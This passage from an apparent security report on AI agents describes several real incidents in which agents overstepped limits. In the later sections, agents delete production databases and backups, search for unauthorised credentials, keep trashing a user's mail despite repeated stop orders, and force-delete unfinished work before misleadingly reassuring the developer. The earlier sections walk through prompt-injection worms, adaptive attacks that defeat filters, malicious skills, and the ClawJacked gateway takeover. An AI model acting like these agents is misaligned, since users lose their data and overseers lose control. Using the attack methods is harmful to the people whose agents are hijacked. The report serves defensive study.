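A changed setting can last just as long. An agent that can write to its own configuration could add an MCP server or turn off approval prompts, and the runtime would apply the change at its next start. Brodt and colleagues list CurXecute, a July 2025 attack on the Cursor editor in which a message from Slack or GitHub bypassed approval, established persistence and ran code through MCP. Dziemian and colleagues also include an attempt to make a coding agent start Claude Code with permission checks turned off.

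Instructions an attacker plants in the agent's memory take effect only when someone uses the agent. With a scheduled task, the attacker could start the agent every night without waiting for a user, and the runtime would treat the task's text as a legitimate request.

Hostile instructions can spread between agents whenever one agent reads what another writes. Researchers showed this in March 2024 with Morris II, a worm that targets email assistants. A hostile email led an assistant to copy the email's instructions into outgoing messages, which the recipients' assistants then read. AgentHopper, from 2025, spread between coding assistants through Git repositories. In an attack called AgentFlayer, a ticket in the project tracker Jira led an agent in Cursor to disclose credentials.

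Once an agent runs the attacker's code, the attack may no longer depend on the agent. In two of the cases, the injected instructions led to the installation of ordinary malware, which then gave the attacker remote control. Resetting the agent would not remove this malware, so the company would have to treat the laptop as compromised.

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table shows 22 that went through at least four stages, though the abstract gives the number as at least 21. None went through more than five. Of the 21 cases from 2025 and 2026, 12 involved persistence and eight involved lateral movement. Neither appeared in the three cases from 2023. Only two of the 36 cases achieved command and control through prompts alone.

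The paper selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. Its counts are good evidence that each stage is possible in real products, but they don't show how often criminals use it.

Protecting an agent's memory can make it less convenient or less useful. Brodt and colleagues rate requiring approval for each memory write as a moderate burden, because it adds a step but keeps the function. Continual resets limit how long an injection can last, but they also remove the continuity that makes memory useful.

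### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI's January 2025 study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a measured injection rate depends on the attacks tested. The researchers tested an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters an attack in the data while working on a legitimate task. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

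Both figures are for the same model, so they compare two attacks and don't measure the effect of any defence. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, which the team hadn't used when developing them. An agent that resists older attacks may therefore still be easy to hijack with new ones.

CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would be almost certain. The lower figure suggests that some attacks almost always failed while others soon succeeded, so the average doesn't show how likely a particular harm is. Downloading and running a malicious script, one of the most damaging attacks,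 had a high success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues report much larger and more recent evidence from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

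Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, they differed by type of agent:

| Type of agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Agents that call tools, such as email or shopping services | 4.82% |
| Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen | 3.13% |
| Coding agents | 2.51% |

The computer-use scenarios took place in web interfaces such as booking systems, so they match browser agents most closely. The ranking of scenario types varies by model. Claude Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in the computer-use scenarios, at 1.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.2% in them. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been easier to resist because they used real transcripts, which probably resembled the models' safety training.

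The 0.5% success rate is calculated over all attempts, including first drafts and beginners' attempts. Participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, which may be the more useful figure for a team whose adversary can keep trying.

The paper describes its rates as an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That description is fair for an attacker who sends a single document without seeing the conversation. A skilled and patient attacker could still do better than the average participant, and the competition didn't test attacks that develop over several turns.

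After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that runs several agents can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the others.

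The choice of model clearly affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, recommends such comparisons to organisations choosing a model.

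All 13 models date from 2025, and results can differ greatly between model generations. When the researchers reran the successful attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A team should therefore ask vendors for results on the exact model and type of agent it plans to use, including how many attempts the testers made and whether they adapted their attacks.

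### Training and filters

Adaptation matters because most published defences perform very well against old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using a competition with more than 500 people and automated searches that rewrote the attack text after every failure. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

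These are the results for several of the prompt-injection defences:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to give it extra attention | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate models that flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
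| PIGuard | Another separate detection model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

In AgentDojo's standard attacks, attackers had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table isn't a ranking.

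The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal might lack, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who emails one company a price list containing hostile instructions gets much less feedback, but can install the same agent at home and practise on it.

Training still helps. Models differed widely in the Gray Swan competition, and Dziemian and colleagues think that each developer's training methods explain the differences better than general ability does. Users also lose little, since the agent works as before. But a company that buys its agents can't retrain them, so in practice it gets this defence by choosing a model.

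Filters are easy to add, but detecting hostile text is harder than their vendors' figures suggest. In one successful attack, the planted text was a short note about a company policy of deleting a temporary tracking file whenever someone reschedules a meeting. Nothing in it looks hostile out of context. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block many real ones, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Each false alarm takes up an employee's time. Filters also need regular updates as attacks change.

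A filter that catches 95% of attacks isn't enough as the only protection. Willison dismisses products that claim this rate because it is a failing grade in web security. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a company that already limits what its agents can do has good reason to filter those out. It shouldn't remove another control because it has bought a filter.

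### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to design the system so that the model reading outside content can't choose the actions, since hostile text will sometimes fool it. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees outside content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this idea. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. The quarantined model reads the notes and supplies the address and name. Hostile text in the notes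 can't add a step because the program is already written.

A hostile instruction in the notes could still change Bob's address to the attacker's, which was the flaw DeepMind found in the two-model design. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may see it. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy might allow the email only if the address is already on a trusted list, and otherwise require the user's approval. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, separating the models protects the choice of steps, while the tracking protects the data that passes through them.

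This is stronger protection than a filter, because the interpreter applies its rules whatever the quarantined model outputs. DeepMind's researchers say that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo, but not prompt injection as a whole. Someone has to write and update the policies. If they are too strict, users face constant approval requests and may start agreeing to everything.

CaMeL also works poorly when the necessary steps are in the untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of such designs. This limit affects much of what coding agents do. For example, an agent that fixes a failing test has to read the error before it can decide what to change.

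Computer-use agents normally look at the screen before each action. Foerster and colleagues tested a design in which the planner can't see the screen and instead writes a plan in advance, with a branch for each expected situation, such as a cookie banner appearing. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

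An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. The researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from the approved plan. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a banner or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

A simpler design sets the list of steps before the agent reads anything but leaves out CaMeL's tracking. Brodt and colleagues rate its effect on usefulness as moderate, and that of full separation as high. But the simpler design is easier to evade, because hostile text can still alter the details of a planned step or plant an instruction that takes effect later, such as when the user says "thanks".

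These designs gain security by giving up flexibility. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who recommend patterns that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Employees install general-purpose agents for that ability, so a company is unlikely to impose such a pattern on every agent.

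A team can keep untrusted text away from an agent when the job is fixed. If the job is to copy a week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet, a small program could fetch the forecast and pass on only seven dates and seven temperatures, rejecting anything that isn't a date or a number. The agent with access to the company's documents would never read the weather service's text. A tampered forecast could still put a wrong temperature in the spreadsheet, but it couldn't carry an instruction to email the company's budget. This doesn't work when an employee asks an agent to deal with whatever messages arrived overnight, because the messages determine what the agent should do. For that kind of work, the team should assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and decide in advance what the agent will be able to reach when it does.

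## Malicious add-ons, exposed services and flawed agent software

Attackers can take over an agent without planting text in a document or web page. An employee might install a hostile skill, open a code repository that changes the agent's settings, or run an agent whose control panel accepts commands from strangers. Malware on a laptop can also start an agent already installed there and give it tasks. These attacks succeed because software accepts something without checking it. Developers can often add the missing check, but nobody can do that for prompt injection.

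### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace where OpenClaw users find skills. Its best-known audit is *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent reviewed all 2,857 skills then on the site and identified 341 as malicious. Yomtov validated every finding. All but six of the malicious skills appeared to come from one campaign.

The campaign's skills looked like ordinary tools, such as YouTube summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Their instructions required the user to install another program first. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't inspect. On a Mac, the user pasted a command into the terminal, and it downloaded a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and documents. The malware itself was never on ClawHub. Snyk, another security company, points out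 that a sandbox around the agent wouldn't stop the malware, because the user runs it.

Some of the other six were harder to spot. Two prediction-market tools contained working code, but a line buried in it gave the attacker full control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Another skill, disguised as a weather tool, sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address. An employee setting up the Monday forecast could easily have installed it.

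Other audits found far fewer malicious skills. For Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on a second marketplace, skills.sh. They used fixed rules and language models to flag skills, then checked the flagged skills by hand. *ClawdPwned* checked ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks in language-model applications.

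| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely | 1.9% |

Part of the gap probably comes from timing and from what each team accepted as proof that a skill was malicious. One campaign produced nearly all of Koi's first total by uploading almost identical skills under many names, so a copy of the marketplace from a few days earlier could contain far fewer malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe their own figure as an undercount. They also report that 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, but this can include harmless skills because a download from an unfamiliar source counts as a critical issue.

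The audits also measured malicious skills as a share of listings rather than of installations. Malicious skills can have high download counts, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate these counts. The audits are good evidence that criminals were using the marketplace heavily in early 2026, but a company can't learn much from them about how many of its employees installed something harmful.

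All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection, which can lead an agent to accept code that a person would reject. The top 100 skills on skills.sh had no critical findings. This is encouraging for short, curated lists, but comparing one site's most popular skills with another site's entire catalogue exaggerates the difference.

### What marketplace checks still miss

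After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and ClawScan, which analyses their code. On 1 June it announced that Nvidia would help with screening too. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace between February and May and found five harmful skills that the first two checks hadn't blocked. (Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so the two companies' findings aren't commercially independent.)

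Two of the five skills reused the fake installation step from the original campaign to deliver new malware. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after Koi had described the method. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill had 22 megabytes of padding in its readme file, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

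The last two add-ons contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, which the publisher could change at any time, and instructed the agent to always recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to let the publisher buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. An antivirus engine has nothing to detect in either, because the harm comes from what the agent does when it follows the instructions.

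ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't give a failure rate. But they do show that a "pass" on a marketplace page isn't enough for a company to approve a skill.

### Vetting, pinning and signing

Someone who installs a skill from a marketplace usually assumes that somebody has checked it and that it won't change. To avoid relying on the first assumption, a company can read the skill's instructions and scripts before anyone installs it. Unit 42 recommends auditing the source files line by line and checking who published them, then monitoring for connections that the documentation doesn't mention. This takes so much work that most companies could only do it for a short list of skills.

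Pinning deals with the second assumption. The company records the exact version it reviewed, along with a cryptographic hash of the files, and the agent rejects anything that doesn't match. For example, the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email, were harmless. In September 2025, its publisher released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. A company that had pinned an earlier version would not have run the malicious one.

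Pinning can't protect against content that a skill fetches while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that runs every few hours and downloads its instructions each time. Whoever controls the server can change what every agent that uses the skill does. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills had outside dependencies that could control their behaviour in this way. The simplest policy is to reject such skills, or to keep a reviewed copy of the content on a company server. A remote MCP server is harder to deal with because its code runs on someone else's computer and the company has no file to pin.

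A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose an impostor who uploads a fake version of a well-known tool. Koi found 29 skills that relied on this kind of impersonation, with names such as "clawhubb". But a signature does not show that a file is safe. The harmful version of postmark-mcp came from the same publisher as the harmless ones, so it could have carried a valid signature.

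A sensible arrangement for most companies is an internal catalogue of vetted, version-pinned skills and MCP servers, with agents set to load add-ons only from it. Someone has to maintain the catalogue, because pinned versions also miss security fixes. If it is too small or updated too slowly, employees will go back to the public marketplace.

### Project files that change an agent's settings

Coding agents read instructions and settings from the project folder they are working in. This lets a team share one set of rules, MCP servers and automatic hooks, but it also lets whoever wrote the repository configure the agent. Developers often open strangers' repositories, for instance to try an open-source library or review a job applicant's coding test, and reasonably assume that looking at code is harmless.

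The security company Check Point showed in February 2026 how that assumption had failed in Claude Code. A repository's settings could define hooks and approve the repository's own MCP servers, so its commands could run before the developer agreed to trust the folder (CVE-2025-59536). A hostile repository could also change the address to which Claude Code sends model requests, so that it sent the developer's API key to the attacker's server before the trust warning appeared (CVE-2026-21852). Anthropic fixed the first flaw in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65, both before Check Point published.

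Cursor had a related problem in 2025 (CVE-2025-54136). It required the developer to approve each MCP server only once and tied that approval to the server's name. Anyone who could edit the repository could later change the command behind that name, and Cursor would run the new command without further approval. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required new approval after any change.

These fixes restore the warning, but the decision still falls to a developer who wants to get on with the work. Once the developer accepts, the repository's hooks and servers run as its author intended. Its instruction files also enter the prompt and can carry an indirect prompt injection. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to review any change to agent settings, as they would for the build system. Claude Code also has a central setting that blocks all hooks except the company's own. It is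 safer to open an unfamiliar repository on a machine that holds no credentials.

### Control panels on the public internet

Owners of an always-on OpenClaw agent give it work and change its settings through the gateway's web page on port 18789. Techzine repeats a claim by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard that the gateway accepts connections from any network by default. OpenClaw's own advisory, republished in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), gives the default as loopback, which allows connections only from the same machine. Most of the exposure therefore seems to come from choices that owners make during or after setup.

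In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, a researcher at the security ratings company Bitsight, describes how users expose the gateway. They want to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they set the gateway to listen on all networks. An error then blocks them, and many get past it by changing a single setting that the documentation warns against. OpenClaw still requires a password or token, but it accepted the letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

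Several companies scanned the internet for exposed gateways in early 2026. Their totals differ widely:

| Source | When | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* | 31 January | Web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances under all three names, on port 18789 only, over daily scans | Over 30,000 |
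| SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* | First 24 hours of scanning | Instances, starting from a search of page titles | Over 40,000 |

Censys counted on a single day and searched only for the two older names, so it missed installations that already displayed the name OpenClaw. Cruz counted every instance that appeared during the period, even if it had gone offline by the end, but missed gateways whose owners had moved them to a different port. SecurityScorecard's first search found 24,034 instances, according to Techzine, and the number kept rising during the study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the total at 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses instead would have lowered it by more than a quarter.

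SecurityScorecard's live count soon passed 135,000. In *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, Constantinescu (2026) treats this as a sign of rapid growth but notes that other counts from the same day were much lower. New installations alone are unlikely to explain such a jump within a day, so a change in what the dashboard counted probably contributed.

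Few of these instances can be assumed to belong to companies. Censys found at least 30% of them on Alibaba Cloud, and Cruz notes that anyone can rent a server for five dollars to try OpenClaw. Bitsight matched addresses to their owners and found the largest group in the technology sector, which includes hosting companies that rent out such servers. It also found instances in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. Cruz considers these more worrying because they may be running inside corporate networks.

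An exposed instance may also be secure enough to keep an attacker out. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach required a token. SecurityScorecard's own article classes 35.4% of instances as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's report on the company's research gives 63%. Both figures count instances that an attacker could break into, whether or not anyone has. The closest thing to evidence of compromise is SecurityScorecard's link between 549 instances, about 1.4% of the total, and earlier breach activity. That link doesn't establish that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

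Attackers look for these gateways. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors ignored the model and tried to send commands directly to the gateway. The SANS Internet Storm Center also recorded 52 requests related to AI tools, including OpenClaw, on a decoy system between 10 March and 13 April.

These scans would not normally find an agent on an employee's laptop, because the office firewall or home router blocks connections from outside. Even if an external scan finds nothing, a colleague's infected machine might be able to connect to the agent's gateway over the internal network. The team therefore has to check the gateway's settings on each laptop. The gateway should accept only local connections and require a long random token, and employees who need remote access should connect through the company's VPN.

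### ClawJacked and the trouble with local connections

Limiting the gateway to local connections works only if everything that connects locally is trustworthy. But a reverse proxy, a program that forwards requests from the internet to the gateway, makes those requests appear to come from the same machine. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* describes a flaw that let outsiders bypass OpenClaw's login in this way.

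A web browser causes the same confusion on an ordinary laptop. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, by Elad Luz of Oasis Security (2026), describes an attack that became known as ClawJacked, in which a website takes control of an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's own computer. The attack requires no installed skill or extension, and it works even when the gateway is closed to the outside world.

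The attack uses a WebSocket, a two-way connection that a web page can open to another program. Browsers normally stop a page from reading responses from other addresses without permission, but that rule doesn't cover WebSockets. The browser only identifies the website that opened the connection, and the receiving program must accept or reject it. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations opened such connections to the user's own machine without a warning. Safari blocked them when the page used HTTPS.

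OpenClaw's gateway checked the website's address only when a connection claimed to come from its dashboard or chat widget. A hostile page could skip this check by claiming to be the command-line program. The page still needed the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute but exempted local connections, and the page's connection was local because the browser was running on the laptop. In Luz's tests, a page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about 30 seconds. Once the page had the password, the gateway approved it as a new device without asking the owner.

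The attacker could then give the agent instructions, read its past conversations, change its approval rules and add scheduled jobs, without the employee doing anything more than opening a web page.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Luz reported the problem. The gateway now checks which website a direct browser connection comes from and limits password attempts over such connections. It also no longer silently approves new devices when a browser connects as anything other than the dashboard. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-32025*, lists all earlier versions as affected. Security teams should search for that number rather than CVE-2026-25253, which is a different OpenClaw flaw from the same period.

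Luz stresses that the attack worked on a gateway running exactly as documented. OpenClaw's more cautious advisory notes that the attack required password login and a guessable password, so an installation with a long random token was much safer. Both descriptions are accurate, and old versions that use a password are the place for a team to start.

ClawJacked was one of several flaws of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28458*, OpenClaw's optional browser relay extension let websites connect locally without a token until version 2026.2.1. NVD also reports that, until version 2026.2.14, a hostile website could open tabs or change cookies through the service OpenClaw uses to control a browser. The developers fixed each service separately, so the next local service they add could repeat the mistake. Any other agent or MCP server that listens on a laptop could have the same flaw. A team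 reviewing one should check what happens when a web page connects to it, and should expect it to require a secret even for local connections.

These fixes do not protect against malware already running on the laptop, which can read the token from the agent's settings and connect as the owner.

### Malware that uses the agents already installed

Malware can also skip the gateway and start an agent from the command line. This happened on 26 August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. According to the Nx team, the attackers had exploited a flawed automated workflow in the project's GitHub repository to steal a token for publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions were available for several hours.

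Installing one of them ran a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other secrets from Macs and Linux machines. The script then looked for Claude Code, Gemini's command-line program and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

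Some people were infected without choosing to install anything. An Nx extension for the VS Code editor fetched the latest release of Nx to check the version number, and this ran the script.

GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in the public repositories and reported that a third of the affected machines had at least one AI command-line program. The security company Wiz found that, in the days after npm removed the packages, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make about 6,700 private repositories public across 480 accounts.

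Ordinary code in the script stole the tokens that led to this second wave, so most of the confirmed damage would have happened without any agents. Some agents also refused the request. The agents gave the attackers a flexible search tool that they didn't have to write, and security software treats it as normal for these programs to read files all over the disk.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available. Cline's developers found no other malicious code, and the installation didn't start OpenClaw's gateway. The confirmed effect was therefore an unwanted agent on developers' machines, but the attacker could have used the same access to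 install other software, including malware.

The token theft probably began with a prompt injection. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a GitHub issue title could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and expose the project's publishing tokens. Cline's developers fixed that vulnerability, but by their own account they revoked the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

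Both attacks relied on the assumption that a new version from the usual source is safe to install. The Nx attack also relied on agents accepting work from any program running under the employee's account. Nx and Cline have since replaced long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived credentials tied to one automated workflow, which leaves less for an attacker to steal.

A company that uses such packages can protect itself by waiting a few days before installing a new version. Others noticed both attacks within hours, so this delay would have avoided them, though the team needs to be able to make exceptions for urgent fixes such as the one for ClawJacked. Blocking the scripts that packages run during installation would also have stopped both attacks, but some legitimate packages need those scripts. Companies can centrally prevent Claude Code from starting with its approval prompts turned off,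 which removes the option that the Nx script used. But malware running under an employee's account can still read every file the employee can, with or without an agent's help.

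## Harmful actions without an attacker

A threat model built only around attackers would not cover an agent that searches for credentials without being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and settings files for other API tokens. The Nx attackers, by contrast, had to ask an agent to search the disk for secrets.

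### Three causes

An agent can cause harm while acting within the wording of an ambiguous or mistaken request. In another example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. If an employee mistakenly asks an agent to delete the wrong folder, an agent that does so will pass a check on whether it followed instructions.

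A model or runtime error can turn a clear request into the wrong action. The model may misjudge what a command will do, or the runtime may lose an instruction when it compacts a long conversation. Suppose an employee tells an agent to draft replies to customers but not to send them. If the compacted version omits the instruction not to send, the agent may send unfinished replies in the employee's name. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, found similar lapses, including agents that deleted something the developer had asked them to keep.

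An agent can also exceed its scope to finish a task, as in the token search. The request is clear and the agent is trying to fulfil it, but it takes a step that nobody authorised. A token it finds this way may belong to a different job and grant far more access than the task needs.

Real incidents can combine these causes. In 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a software company for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026), so one mistake destroyed both.

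### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed.

The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she reported that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The agent then started putting old mail in the trash. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of removing everything from before 15 February except messages on a keep list.

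Yue was watching from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, stopped it by killing all the processes there. TechTarget reported that she lost hundreds of emails.

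Yue had only the chat on her phone, so her order to stop had to pass through the software she was trying to stop. 3DTested reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". Her messages contained other words too, so the runtime may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. That explanation is plausible, but her posts don't confirm it.

Yue's restriction existed only as text in the prompt. With a read-only email credential, the agent could have made its suggestions but not deleted anything, no matter how much of the conversation it lost. She also needed a way to stop the agent from outside the chat. Many companies lack one. TechTarget cites a Cloud Security Alliance finding that about 58% of organisations monitor their agents but only 37% can stop one when something goes wrong.

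### A coding agent that deleted unfinished work

A developer's account published by Mergify includes the exact command that destroyed the work. The developer had 29 Git worktrees, extra working folders attached to one repository. Claude Code had already removed one whose folder no longer existed. The developer then told it "Yeah go ahead", intending it to check the rest, identify those that were out of date and perhaps list them.

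Claude Code ran a loop that used Git's "force" option to remove every worktree. Without that option, Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. The agent had needed the option for the first removal and kept using it for the rest. The developer lost several half-finished features. The agent reassured the developer that the branches still existed, which was true, but branches don't store uncommitted work.

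Anthropic has since changed auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second model checks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode now blocks several Git commands unless the user asked to discard local work, and blocks commands that tear down cloud infrastructure unless the user named the specific system. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the second model now receives the repository's status, including any uncommitted work, before a command that could discard that work.

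Anthropic doesn't connect these changes to the Mergify case, and the release notes don't include the command that removed the worktrees. The checking model might also have accepted the developer's vague reply, "Yeah go ahead", as permission. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their scope, the model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent.

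Willison trusts a sandbox with fixed rules more than a check that relies on a model. A sandbox might not have helped here, because the worktrees were inside the project folder, where a coding agent normally needs to write. A recent backup outside the agent's reach would have saved the work.

### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" in a set of voluntary incident practices. It is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to the National Law Review, these policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight.

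A case from July 2025 fits this definition well. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Yue's case also seems to fit, since the loss of her instruction didn't amount to a new one. The Mergify case is harder to classify because the developer told the agent to go ahead. Anthropic's token search broke an implicit limit but may not have been significant enough to qualify. It could instead be a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

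"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes prompt injection, because the attacker's text directed the agent even though the employee never asked for the action. It also excludes a model with a deliberate backdoor. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into someone else's system uninstructed.

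The distinction affects what investigators look for. If Yue's agent had deleted her mail because of hidden text in a message, they would need to find that message and check who else received it. Since compaction was the apparent cause, they would instead examine how the runtime shortens conversations.

During an incident, though, the team may not know which kind it is dealing with. In a sponsored article summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a specialist at the identity-security company BeyondTrust objects that the agent's intent is often unknown at that point, while its identity, permissions and actions are on record. BeyondTrust has a product to sell, but the objection is sound. A team should contain the agent first and classify the event after reading the logs.

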